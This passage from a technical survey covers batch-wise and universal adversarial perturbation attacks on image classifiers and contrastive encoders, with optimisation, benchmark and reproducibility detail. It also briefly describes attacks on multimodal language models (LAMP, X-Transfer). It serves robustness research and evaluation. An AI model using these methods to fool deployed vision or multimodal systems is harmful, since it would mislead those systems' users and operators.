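Fort tested how many images a single perturbation can move to separately chosen classes. He assigned each image a random target class and minimised the average cross-entropy between the network's predictions and those targets. He used a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes and CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. After 200 optimisation steps, the network assigned every image to its target class in batches of up to about 160 images.

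In larger batches, the attack succeeded on more images in total but failed on some. Fort suggested that the optimiser was concentrating on the easier images. An average loss allows this because it can fall without progress on every image. The optimiser can also keep lowering the loss on an image that has already reached its target.

Fort measured perturbation size without fixing a maximum and described the values as large compared with the usual 8/255, so the limit of 160 does not apply to a standard perturbation budget. Higher resolution allowed more simultaneous successes with a smaller maximum pixel change.

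In another experiment, Fort replaced the distinct images with 64 copies of one image, each with different random noise, and gave each copy its own target class. With little noise the attack failed, because one perturbation cannot send nearly identical inputs to 64 different classes. At a noise level of about 0.3, the copies became as easy to attack as 64 distinct images, and by then the network no longer recognised the original class.

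The number of images that Fort could attack together also depended on the victim model. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced this number, while training a network on randomly permuted labels increased it.

Fort used these results to estimate how many regions of confident classification surround an image. In his simple model, a random perturbation sends each image to any of $C$ classes with equal probability, independently of the others. The probability that it sends $n$ images to their chosen target classes is then $C^{-n}$, so there must be roughly $C^n$ regions for such a perturbation to exist. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, that is $10^{300}$ regions. The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption, and gradient search does not sample perturbations at random.

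### A "batch attack" that sees only decisions

*Decision-BADGE* (Yu, Jeon and Hwang, 2023) uses "batch attack" for a method that finds a universal perturbation without gradients. The attacker sees only the class that the victim model predicts for each image. A small change to the perturbation rarely alters the prediction for a single image, so one image usually doesn't show which way to adjust the perturbation. Accuracy over a batch is a finer measure, because it can change by one image at a time.

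At each update, the attacker draws a random pattern $u$ and measures the victim's accuracy on the batch with $p+u$ and with $p-u$, where $p$ is the current perturbation. If the victim classifies 100 images correctly with $p+u$ and 103 with $p-u$, the attacker moves towards $p+u$. The step size partly depends on the size of this difference. Batch accuracy averages each image's separate result, so using more images reduces noise in the measurement without coupling the loss.

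Yu and colleagues tested different batch sizes in attacks on a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale and about 200,000 updates for each batch size. The last column below is calculated using two evaluations of the batch per update.

| Batch size | Attack success | Time in seconds | Image evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.03% | 2,931 | 0.4 million |
| 32 | 83.39% | 3,069 | 12.8 million |
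| 64 | 86.97% | 4,132 | 25.6 million |
| 128 | 85.99% | 5,485 | 51.1 million |
| 256 | 87.71% | 8,679 | 102.3 million |
| 512 | 87.40% | 15,225 | 204.7 million |

Nearly all the improvement comes between 1 and 32 images. The experiment held the number of updates constant, so larger batches also used far more queries, and the table doesn't show which batch size works best for a fixed number of queries. Yu and colleagues left query efficiency to future work. For comparison, random noise with the same Euclidean length as their optimised perturbation succeeded on 10.53% of images.

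Evolutionary search also works without gradients, but *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom explored it for universal attacks.

### When small batches give unstable gradients

Attackers with access to gradients usually optimise a universal perturbation one mini-batch at a time. The common baseline, SPGD, averages the gradient over each mini-batch and updates the perturbation using the sign of that average. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that gradients from successive small batches often point in different directions, and that the sign operation makes this worse.

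In their example, one entry of the gradient is −0.01 on one batch and 1.00 on the next. The sign steps are −1 and +1, so they cancel, even though the upward gradient is a hundred times larger. Adding the gradients before taking the sign gives 0.99 and therefore an upward step. If the entries were −0.8 and 0.8, adding them first would make no difference, because the images really would conflict.

Larger batches make the gradient more stable and require fewer sign steps. However, Liu and colleagues found in their experiments that very large batches made the perturbation less successful on new images. They attributed this to sharp local optima, by analogy with findings on network training.

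Stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) starts with a large batch and draws small batches from it. The attacker takes a trial step on each small batch and records the gradient. After the last trial step, the attacker returns to the starting perturbation, adds up the recorded gradients and takes one sign step. For the VGG16 network, each large batch held 250 images, and each update used 100 trial steps on ten images each.

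Liu and colleagues measured the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changes. With perturbations built from only 500 images, the fooling ratio averaged over five ImageNet networks was 62.98% for SPGD and 78.60% for SGA. SGA computes more gradients, but this does not fully explain the gain, because a variant that took the same trial steps and kept the final trial perturbation, instead of summing the gradients, worked markedly less well.

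A single image with a very high loss can also dominate the average. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues followed earlier work and capped each image's cross-entropy at 9. The loss is constant above the cap, so an image that exceeds it contributes nothing to the gradient.

### Universal perturbations since 2025

DM-UAP, by Zhang and colleagues, makes each mini-batch harder to attack before updating the shared perturbation. It slightly adjusts the network's parameters, and then the images, to lower the classification loss. In tests across the same five networks, DM-UAP's average fooling ratio was 12.1 points above SGA's with 500 training images and 2.8 points above it with 10,000, so the adjustments help most when images are scarce. The five networks are old, and there is little room for improvement when the attacker has full access to them. DM-UAP averaged 95.92% in that setting, and Liu and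 colleagues had already reported 95.93% for SGA.

Newer work targets CLIP, a family of models with an image encoder and a text encoder trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's contrastive training loss compares every image in a batch with every caption, but an attacker doesn't have to use it. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) instead minimises the cosine similarity between each image's clean and perturbed embeddings, averaged over images, so each term in the loss involves only one image.

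Huang and colleagues tested a single perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, on nine CLIP encoders that they had not used to build it. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the attack removed 48.4% of the clean score when they built the perturbation on one encoder and 75.6% when they drew on a pool of 64. The best earlier method removed 51.6%. A separable loss was thus enough for a large effect, and the gain came from using more encoders. On models that generate text, the effect of the 64-encoder perturbation varied widely, from 67.3% for BLIP2 to 4.0% for MiniGPT-4 on the question-answering dataset VizWiz.

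*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also builds its perturbation with CLIP, but steers many images to the same chosen class. This is easier to do with a shared perturbation than reaching Fort's random targets, which required the same perturbation to have a different effect on each image.

### Universal attacks that do couple images

An attack that shares one perturbation across images can also include a coupled loss term. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, Li, Yang and colleagues combine an ordinary per-image loss with a term that makes the network respond similarly to all perturbed images. They scale each image's output vector to length 1, place the vectors in a matrix $A$ and minimise $\log\det(A^\top A)$. For two images whose outputs have cosine similarity $c$, this equals $\log(1-c^2)$. Since $c$ depends on both outputs, the term would still couple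 the images even if each had its own perturbation.

Li and colleagues tested the coupling term without real training images. Adding it raised the average fooling ratio over five networks from 86.68% to 87.95%, a modest gain. The ratio rose by 2.5 points on GoogleNet and 0.4 on AlexNet.

The victim model can also couple the samples. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) attacks language models that accept several images in one prompt. It learns a small set of universal perturbations and applies them to some of the images. The model's attention layers combine information from all the images, so the probability of the correct answer depends on several perturbations together. A further loss term increases attention from unperturbed parts of the prompt to the perturbed images, which spreads the effect to images the attacker cannot alter.

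### Processing a batch for speed

Researchers also run ordinary attacks on batches simply because graphics processors handle many images at once. In DM-UAP, for example, Zhang and colleagues adjust the images by running PGD with a Euclidean budget on all 125 images of a mini-batch in parallel. PGD updates each image using the gradient of that image's own loss. The other images affect this update only because the preceding step tuned the network on their clean versions, and their current perturbations have no effect.

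A separable loss stays separable under this kind of processing, but the rest of the code must also keep each image's update independent of the others. Batch normalisation in training mode breaks this independence. Dividing the gradient by its length over the whole batch would also break it, because an image with a large gradient would shrink the steps for the others. Zhang and colleagues instead divide each image's gradient by its own length.

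### What the terms mean in different papers

Work on universal perturbations uses "instance-specific" for attacks that give each image its own perturbation. The term applies regardless of the loss, so it also fits CLAE, whose loss is jointly coupled. The usual opposite, "instance-agnostic", is used less consistently. *Dual-Flow* (2025) uses it for a generator that produces a perturbation for a given image from that image and a target class.

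| Term | Used by | Meaning | Does the loss couple images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-wise | Petrov and Kwiatkowska | The loss takes one input | No |
| Instance-wise | Kim and colleagues | The attack makes the network confuse one image with another | No, the companions stay fixed |
| Batch-wise | Petrov and Kwiatkowska | The loss takes a batch of inputs | It can, but need not |
| Instance-specific | Liu and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Each image has its own perturbation | The term leaves this open |
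| Sample-specific | Huang and colleagues | Same as instance-specific | The term leaves this open |
| Image-dependent | Yu and colleagues | Same as instance-specific | The term leaves this open |
| Universal | Huang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Many images share one perturbation | Usually no |
| Instance-agnostic | Liu and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Same as universal | Usually no, but Li and colleagues add a coupled term |
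| Instance-agnostic | *Dual-Flow* | One generator produces a perturbation for each image | The term leaves this open |
| Batch attack | Yu and colleagues | A universal perturbation found from decisions on batches | No |
| Multi-attack | Fort | A shared perturbation sends each image to its own target class | No |

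## How the optimisation changes

Batch-wise PGD runs almost the same loop as PGD on separate images. But with a jointly coupled loss, each image's gradient depends on how the attack has changed the others, and a step that would work for one image alone can fail when all the images are updated at once. Batch size also starts to affect the result, sometimes through the coupling and sometimes through unrelated implementation details.

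### One iteration, line by line

Before the first iteration, the attacker adds random noise within the budget to every image. One iteration then looks like this, with stars on the lines that differ from $N$ separate runs:

```
1  for each i:  z[i] = f(x_adv[i])
2  loss = batch_loss(z[1], ..., z[N], clean views)        *
3  for each i:  g[i] = gradient of loss for x_adv[i]      *
4  for each i:  x_adv[i] = x_adv[i] + alpha * sign(g[i])  *
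5  for each i:  x_adv[i] = clip(project(x_adv[i], x[i], epsilon))
```

In line 2, separate instance-wise attacks would compute $N$ losses instead of one. In line 3, each image's gradient would depend on a single perturbed image, while in the batch-wise attack it can depend on all of them. The arithmetic in line 4 is the same in both cases, but with a coupled loss, it matters that the attack updates every image before recomputing the loss. Line 5 does not change, because projecting one image has no effect on another.

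By the chain rule, the pixel gradient for image $k$ is

$$g_k = J_k^\top \frac{\partial \bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial z_k}$$

where $J_k$ holds the derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to the pixels of image $k$. In evaluation mode, $J_k$ depends on that image alone, so the companions can only enter through the second factor, the gradient for the embedding.

### The gradient for one perturbed embedding

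Suppose that each image has a clean view with embedding $c_i$ and a perturbed view with embedding $z_i$. One contrastive loss for the batch, in the form that Petrov and Kwiatkowska give for CLAE, is

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top c_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(z_j^\top c_i/\tau)}$$

The embedding $z_k$ appears in the numerator of term $k$ and in the denominators of all $N$ terms. Let $p_{ik}$ be its share of the denominator of term $i$:

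$$p_{ik} = \frac{\exp(z_k^\top c_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j^\top c_i/\tau)}$$

The numerator of term $k$ contributes $-c_k/\tau$ to the gradient, and the denominator of each term $i$ contributes $p_{ik}c_i/\tau$. Adding these up gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[-(1-p_{kk})\,c_k + \sum_{i \neq k} p_{ik}\,c_i\Big]$$

The first part comes from the image's own pair and pushes the image's embedding away from its clean view. The sum comes from the companions and pulls the embedding towards their clean views. The perturbed companions appear only in the shares, whose denominators each contain all of $z_1, \dots, z_N$. They therefore change the weight of each direction without adding new ones.

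Take a batch of two images with these values of $z_k^\top c_i/\tau$:

| | Clean view 1 | Clean view 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed view 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Perturbed view 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each column has its own denominator. The share of $z_1$ is 0.731 in the first column and 0.269 in the second, so its gradient is proportional to $-0.269\,c_1 + 0.269\,c_2$. If the attack changes the second image so that its row becomes 1.5 and 1, the gradient for $z_1$ becomes $-0.378\,c_1 + 0.5\,c_2$, even though the first image is unchanged.

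Computing the shares across the rows instead of down the columns gives a separable loss. Row 1 contains only $z_1$ and clean views, so its weights stay at 0.269 however the second image changes. The same table of similarities can therefore give a jointly coupled attack if the denominator sums down the columns, or an instance-wise attack if it sums across the rows.

Differentiating the column version once more gives the mixed derivative for two perturbed embeddings $z_k$ and $z_j$:

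$$\frac{\partial^2 \bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial z_k\,\partial z_j} = -\frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_{i} p_{ik}\,p_{ij}\,c_i c_i^\top$$

Two images interact strongly only if both have a large share in the denominator for the same clean view. In a large batch of dissimilar images, the product of their shares is tiny for most pairs.

### When simultaneous steps defeat each other

The gradient for one image measures the effect of moving that image while the others stay fixed, but a simultaneous step moves them all. Suppose an attacker maximises $-(a+b-1)^2$ from $a = b = 0$, using sign steps of size 1. Both gradients are 2, so the attack raises both variables. Raising either one alone would lift the value from −1 to its maximum of 0, but raising both overshoots and leaves the value at −1. Both gradients are then −2, so the next step returns the attack to where it started.

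| Update rule | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, step 1 | (1, 1), value −1 | (0, 0), value −1 | (1, 1), value −1 |
| Alternating, step 1 | (1, 0), value 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Simultaneous, step 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5), value 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Simultaneous, step 0.3 | (0.3, 0.3), value −0.16 | (0.6, 0.6), value −0.04 | (0.3, 0.3), value −0.16 |

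Smaller steps reduce the overshoot, but fixed-size sign steps can still oscillate around the maximum. The overshoot also grows with the batch size. With $N$ variables and the target sum still 1, moving every variable by 1 at the same time takes the value to $-(N-1)^2$, which is −81 for ten variables. Steps proportional to the gradient shrink near the maximum, but here they converge only if the step size is below $1/N$.

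The four-evaluation check for coupling measures this effect. The gain from moving two inputs together equals the sum of their separate gains plus the result of the check. In the example, the joint gain is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$.

A contrastive loss is less prone to this failure than the example suggests. The column loss above is a linear function of the perturbed embeddings plus logarithms of sums of exponentials, so it is convex in those embeddings. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so a joint step with a positive first-order gain always raises it. With a linear encoder and no rescaling of the embeddings, simultaneous sign steps therefore never lower this loss. Deep encoders are not linear, and many methods scale embeddings to length 1, so the guarantee does not hold in practice.

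The gains from separate perturbations also don't add up when the attack perturbs both views of an image. Suppose that the two views start with identical embeddings of length 1, a fixed companion lies 60 degrees away, and $\tau = 0.5$. Turning one view 20 degrees towards the companion raises the two views' summed loss by 0.255. Turning both raises it by 0.346, about a third less than the expected 0.510, because the two views remain identical.

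Alternating updates avoid most of this waste. The attacker moves each image after seeing where the previous one went, so in the example above the sum overshoots by at most one step instead of $N$. This is slower because the processor has to handle the images one after another. Moving the images in a few groups is a compromise between speed and overshoot.

Adapting the step size is a remedy that needs less computation, and some evidence from instance-wise attacks supports it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all of them normalised or projected the gradient so that its length did not determine the length of the step. However, these attacks treat each image separately, so the comparison does not measure how much adaptive step sizes help against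 coupling.

Keeping the best result instead of the last one also helps, but "best" can mean best for each image or best for the whole batch. AttackBench stores the best perturbation found for each image, which is right when each image has its own success score. With a coupled loss, this can combine perturbations from different iterations that do not work together. In the example above, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both maximise the loss, but taking $a$ from the first and $b$ from the second gives (1, 1), with a value of −1. If the batch loss is the goal, the attacker has to store the perturbations for the whole batch from a single iteration.

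### Averaging the loss or summing it

Some effects of batch size have nothing to do with coupling. Averaging a separable loss over a batch, instead of summing it, divides every image's gradient by $N$. Whether this weakens the attack depends on how the code turns the gradient into a step:

| Step for image $i$ | Effect of dividing $g_i$ by $N$, in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|
| $\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$ | None |
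| $\alpha\,g_i/\lVert g_i \rVert$ | None |
| $\alpha\,g_i$ | The step becomes $N$ times shorter |

For example, suppose the gradient has a constant length of 2 and $\alpha = 0.1$. With the third rule, an image attacked alone moves 0.2 per step and reaches a Euclidean budget of 0.5 in three steps. In a batch of 128 with an averaged loss, it moves 0.0016 per step and covers only a tenth of the budget in 32 steps.

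Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured how batch size affects attacks that average the classification loss over the batch. They attacked four ImageNet classifiers on 10,000 photographs, using batches of 1 to 128 images, and averaged the results over five runs. With 32 steps of PGD under a Euclidean budget, the success rate against InceptionV3 was 94.54% when they attacked images one at a time and 85.47% in batches of 128. Larger batches lowered the success rate for every model and attack, though less under the maximum norm. Summing the loss instead of averaging it lessened the drop.

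The cause of the drop is less clear than the remedy. Redgrave and Crum attribute it to vanishing gradients, but their formula for the Euclidean step divides the gradient by its own length, so the factor of $1/128$ should cancel. Ordinary rounding doesn't explain the drop either, because all their batch sizes are powers of two, and dividing a binary floating-point number by a power of two is exact unless the result is too small to represent.

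Their experiments with 16-bit numbers, which have a much narrower range, do point to a problem of numerical scale. Lower precision weakened the attack at every batch size, yet in large batches attacks using the summed loss in 16 bits were often stronger than those using the averaged loss in 32 bits. One possible cause is a safeguard against division by zero. If the code treats any gradient length below $10^{-6}$ as $10^{-6}$, an image with a gradient of length $10^{-5}$ takes a full step when attacked alone, but only 7.8% of one when averaging over a batch of 128 divides its gradient by 128. None of their four sets of experiments tests the effect of such a safeguard separately.

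Whatever the exact cause, this is not coupling, because the loss has one term per image and the factor $1/N$ does not depend on which images are in the batch or how the attack has perturbed them. Two tests can distinguish scaling from coupling. Multiplying the loss by $N$ removes the scaling but leaves any coupling in place. Replacing the other images in the batch while keeping $N$ fixed keeps the scaling the same, but changes an image's perturbation if its loss depends on those other images.

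The weaker attack can make a model look more robust than it is, and using it in adversarial training can produce a less robust model. Redgrave and Crum caution that summing the loss is harder to adopt in training, where the step size and other settings may need to change with the batch size. But the attack and the parameter update compute gradients separately, so the code can sum the loss for the attack and average it for the update.

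### The same image in a different batch

When the loss depends on an image's companions in the batch, the image's perturbation varies from batch to batch. How much it varies depends on the companions' shares in the gradient formula. Replacing one companion changes little when many have similar shares, but it can reverse the perturbation's direction when that companion dominates. Ho and Vasconcelos attribute the weaker effect of their attack to perturbation directions that vary between batches.

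Random batches add variation to the results. Attacking the test set several times with different random batches would show how large this variation is. Even with a fixed batch size, some images can end up in a smaller batch. For example, dividing a test set of 10,000 images into batches of 128 leaves a last batch of 16.

Loss values are not comparable across batch sizes. If all similarities are equal, the SimCLR loss is $\log(2N-1)$, which is 4.84 for 64 images and 6.24 for 256. An attack that reaches a loss of 5 has therefore made the encoder worse than chance in a batch of 64, but not in a batch of 256.

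Batch composition can matter even when the perturbations are not jointly coupled. In the targeted attack that Petrov and Kwiatkowska used for adversarial training, each image is perturbed so that its representation moves towards the clean representation of its neighbour in the batch. In their pseudocode, the targets are the list of clean representations shifted by one place. Each term of the loss contains only one perturbed image, so the loss is separable, but reordering the batch can change the targets.

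### What coupling costs

A contrastive loss on $N$ images needs about $N^2$ similarities, while the number of encoder passes grows only in proportion to $N$. At ordinary batch sizes, the similarities still add little computation. For 256 images with 128-dimensional embeddings, they take about 8 million multiplications, while a ResNet-50 forward pass takes roughly 4 billion per image, or about a trillion for the batch. Storing the similarities as 32-bit numbers takes a quarter of a megabyte for 256 images, but over 4 gigabytes for 32,768.

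Memory for the encoder usually runs out first. Backpropagation needs the intermediate activations of every image, and a coupled loss requires all $N$ embeddings before the attacker can compute any gradient. An instance-wise attack can process the images in smaller groups and get the same result. With a coupled loss, smaller groups would change each image's companions and therefore the attack. Petrov and Kwiatkowska reduced their batch size from 256 to 192 so that adversarial training would fit on four graphics cards. The smaller batch did not reduce the number of negatives per image, because MoCo v2 takes its negatives from a queue of stored vectors.

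The attacker can also save memory by using the chain rule. They first encode all the images without keeping activations and compute $\partial\bar{\mathcal{L}}/\partial z_k$ for each embedding. They then encode the images again in small groups and multiply each stored gradient by $J_k^\top$. This gives the exact gradient of the full batch loss but requires one extra forward pass per image. The encoder must be in evaluation mode, because batch statistics from a small group would differ from those of the full batch.

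Coupling also makes early stopping harder. An instance-wise attack can drop an image as soon as that image fools the model and use the remaining computation on the others. With a coupled loss, dropping an image changes the gradients for the rest. The attacker can instead freeze that image and keep its embedding in the loss.

### Normalisation mode and rounding

Batch normalisation in training mode adds cross terms inside the encoder. For two different images with activations $h_i$ and $h_k$, which the batch mean and standard deviation $\sigma$ normalise to $h_i'$ and $h_k'$,

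$$\frac{\partial h_i'}{\partial h_k} = -\frac{1 + h_i'h_k'}{N\sigma}$$

When batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics, the gradient of the batch loss with respect to image $k$'s pixels includes that image's effect on every output in the batch. Image $k$ affects the other outputs through the shared mean and variance. Each of the other $N-1$ images contributes a term of order $1/N$ to the gradient, so the sum of these terms can be significant even in a large batch.

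Training mode can also change the model during the attack. Each forward pass updates the running mean and variance that the network later uses in evaluation mode. At PyTorch's default setting, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate, so after 20 steps only 12% of the original estimate remains and the rest comes from the images under attack. Code that runs the attack in training mode has to save and restore these statistics to measure the original model.

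*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) proposes a statistical correction to the batch mean and variance, and reports accuracy under FGSM and PGD by batch size. In the same attack setting on CIFAR-10, a version with a corrected mean kept 34.4% accuracy with batches of 32 and 16.6% with batches of 128. Batch size also affects how a network trains, so these figures do not isolate its effect on the attack.

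Evaluation mode removes the shared statistics but not every numerical effect of batch size. Floating-point addition rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), standard libraries choose their multiplication routines partly by input shape, and different routines can add in different orders. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes batch-dependent differences in text-to-image models on GPUs, even with a fixed random seed.

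A sign step can magnify such differences. If rounding changes a gradient entry from $10^{-9}$ to $-10^{-9}$, the pixel moves by $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. To first order this hardly affects the loss, but the two runs continue from different images. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) found that the order of additions alone can cause misclassification, especially near the decision boundary, and that standard tests may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6% when they ignore it. A small difference in score between two batch sizes is therefore weak evidence of coupling. Repeating the four-evaluation check in 64-bit arithmetic reduces the rounding error.

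### What a report has to fix

Published results for ordinary attacks already depend heavily on details that many papers leave out. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks they tested, with 100% for matching it. On CIFAR-10, APGD, a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, scored 90.9% in its original implementation and 26% in another library. The library's version used five random starts instead of one and used up the fixed query budget before it could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, two versions of the same attack with different default losses scored 95.9% and 36.2% under a Euclidean budget.

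Batch processing let a single image stop the whole run in one implementation, which crashed unless its starting points fooled the model on every image. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise users to audit an implementation before relying on it.

AttackBench treats images as separate. It files each result under a code computed from the clean image, so that the order of processing doesn't matter, and counts forward and backward passes per image. Under a coupled loss, the clean image no longer identifies the result, because the perturbation also depends on the rest of the batch. The per-image count can also be too low. If an attacker perturbs 127 other images only to improve the attack on one, the passes for all 128 should count towards that one.

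To make a batch-wise attack reproducible, a report has to fix the following choices in addition to the usual budget, step size and number of steps:

| Choice | What to state |
|---|---|
| Batches | Size, order or random seed, treatment of the last incomplete batch, and source of any stored negatives |
| Loss | Which views the attack perturbs, whether companions enter in clean or perturbed form, temperature, and sum or mean |
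| Step | Sign, raw gradient or normalised gradient; for the last, whether the length is per image or per batch |
| Order of updates | All images together, in groups, or one at a time |
| Random alterations | Whether crops and colour changes stay fixed during the attack or change at each step |
| Normalisation | Training or evaluation mode, and whether the attack updates the running statistics |
| Restarts and selection | Last result, best result per image, or best result for the whole batch |
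| Computation | Forward and backward passes, including those for companions, and the numerical precision, hardware and software versions |

The choice under "Restarts and selection" can by itself change the reported success rate. Suppose an attack on two images has two random starts, and the first run fools the classifier on one image while the second fools it on the other. Selecting the best result for each image gives a success rate of 100%, while selecting the best whole batch gives 50%. The higher figure is valid if the classifier treats inputs separately, because the attacker can submit the version of each image that fooled it. If the classifier normalises over the batch it receives, the attacker has to test the combined batch before claiming 100%.

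## Published contrastive attacks: CLAE, ACL and AdvCL

Petrov and Kwiatkowska list CLAE, AdvCL and two of ACL's three variants as examples of batch-wise attacks. Each method attacks an encoder during contrastive training and trains it on the perturbed images. The methods date from 2020 and 2021, and most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The losses are still worth examining because Petrov and Kwiatkowska's framework treats companion samples differently from the original definitions of ACL's third variant and AdvCL.

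### How CLAE perturbs a batch

Contrastive training usually draws the random alterations of an image without regard to how hard they make the task. Ho and Vasconcelos wanted the alterations that raise the loss most. Searching through crops and colour changes is difficult, so they kept one altered view of each image and replaced the other with an adversarially perturbed copy of that view. If $q_i$ is the altered view of image $i$, the attack solves

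$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{\exp\big(f(q_i+\delta_i)^\top f(q_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(f(q_k+\delta_k)^\top f(q_i)/\tau\big)}$$

The contrastive loss can be read as a classification loss in which the embeddings of the perturbed views are the classifier's weights, one set per image. CLAE therefore changes the weights, whereas an ordinary attack changes the input to a fixed classifier. Because the classifier uses all $N$ sets of weights on every example in the batch, each $\delta_k$ appears in all $N$ denominators, and the loss is jointly coupled.

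One training step runs as follows:

1. Make two random alterations, $p_i$ and $q_i$, of each image.
2. Compute the contrastive loss with $q_i$ in both roles, as weights and as example.
3. Take the gradient for the weights and move each $q_k$ by $\epsilon$ along its sign.
4. Add the ordinary loss, with the $p_i$ as weights, to $\alpha$ times the loss with the perturbed views as weights, and update the encoder on the total.

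Because $q_k$ plays both roles at the start, code that reproduces the attack has to hold the examples' embeddings constant in step 3. Otherwise, the gradient will also include the effect of changing the examples. The paper bounds $\delta$ in the Euclidean norm, but a sign step of size $\epsilon$ moves every pixel by $\epsilon$. For a 32-by-32 colour image and $\epsilon = 0.03$, the Euclidean length of that step is 1.66, well above $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ works as a maximum-norm budget.

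Ho and Vasconcelos gave clean and perturbed images separate batch-normalisation layers, following earlier work on supervised training. The layers for perturbed images update their running statistics slowly, keeping 99% of the old estimate each time.

### What a single step can use

CLAE normally takes only one FGSM step, which limits the effect of the coupling. It computes all $N$ gradients at the clean views, so each image's perturbation is the same as it would be if its companions were held fixed at their clean views. The perturbed images interact only afterwards, when the training loss uses all of them at once.

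The starting point also determines the step's direction, because the perturbed view and its partner are identical there. In SimCLR, where embeddings have length 1, their similarity therefore contributes no gradient. The direction comes entirely from the other images' terms, in which image $k$ is a negative. The step makes each image a harder negative for the other images and lowers the similarity within its own pair only as a side effect.

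Petrov and Kwiatkowska write the loss slightly differently, using a separate view of image $i$ as the example. An image's own pair would then usually contribute to the gradient from the start.

An iterative attack could adjust each image's perturbation to account for those of the other images in the batch. Ho and Vasconcelos found that PGD on CIFAR-100 gave slightly worse representations than FGSM, though better than training without an attack. This doesn't show that this coupling is harmful, since PGD also differs from FGSM in how strongly it perturbs each image.

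### What CLAE gained

CLAE's purpose is a better representation, not a robust one, so the main test is accuracy on clean images. Ho and Vasconcelos froze each trained encoder and fitted a logistic regression to its features. They added the attack to three contrastive methods: a plain contrastive loss, SimCLR, and UEL, which adds a penalty for recognising two different images as the same one. Each cell gives accuracy without the attack and then with it, at $\epsilon = 0.03$:

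| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | tinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 79.65% → 79.94% | 51.82% → 52.04% | 31.71% → 32.82% |
| UEL | 80.63% → 80.94% | 52.99% → 54.27% | 32.32% → 33.72% |
| SimCLR | 83.27% → 83.32% | 53.79% → 55.52% | 40.11% → 41.62% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are close to the reported variation between runs, which was 0.13 to 0.43 points for these entries. SimCLR's gain of 1.73 points on CIFAR-100 is much larger than that variation. When evaluated with a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of logistic regression, the same encoder improved from 34.94% to 38.89%.

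Ho and Vasconcelos also trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where CLAE raised accuracy from 61.7% to 62.4%. When they transferred those encoders to eight other datasets, CLAE scored higher on seven and tied on the eighth, a set of pet photographs. The attack helped larger encoders more. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-101 added up to five points with the attack and at most one without it.

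The batch-size experiment is the most relevant to companions. Larger batches improved SimCLR with and without the attack, but accuracy depended less on batch size with the attack. On CIFAR-100, CLAE reached 54% with batches of 64, while plain SimCLR reached 53.79% with batches of 256, though this difference of 0.2 points is no larger than the variation between runs. Harder negatives could explain the weaker dependence on batch size, because a small batch contains few difficult companions by chance and the attack makes the existing ones more difficult.

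Results were similar with longer training. CLAE trained for 300 epochs nearly matched plain SimCLR trained for 400, and CLAE trained for 400 epochs beat SimCLR trained for 500. The advantage disappears when training is measured in computation instead of epochs. Plain SimCLR encodes two views of each image per step, while CLAE needs about two more passes, one to find the perturbation and one to train on it.

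Random noise of the same size raised the contrastive loss less than the attack did, so following the gradient matters. This comparison can't show whether the companions matter, because noise uses neither them nor the image's own gradient.

The attack was also weaker than supervised attacks. CLAE's perturbed images lowered the downstream classifier's accuracy by only 20%, and their batch-normalisation statistics differed less from those of clean images than in supervised training. Ho and Vasconcelos attribute both effects to perturbation directions that vary between batches, because each new batch supplies new classifier weights. A fixed-companion loss would have the same problem, since its weights also change with the batch. The choice of loss may also contribute, because CLAE raises a contrastive loss and affects the classifier only indirectly, whereas a supervised attack raises the classifier's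 own loss.

### ACL's three variants

Jiang and colleagues wanted robust encoders. They reasoned that small changes to an input can fool a network partly because they cause large changes in its features. Contrastive training already teaches the network to keep its features stable under cropping and colour changes, so they added adversarial perturbations as another type of change.

Their attack uses PGD to raise NT-Xent, the SimCLR loss. They compared three ways of building it into training:

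- The adversarial-to-adversarial variant perturbs both views of each image, and the encoder learns to bring the two perturbed views together.
- The adversarial-to-standard variant perturbs one view and leaves the other clean.
- The dual-stream variant uses four views per image. It computes one contrastive loss on two clean views and another on two perturbed views, and adds them with equal weight.

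For a mini-batch with views $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{x}'$, the attack with two perturbed views is

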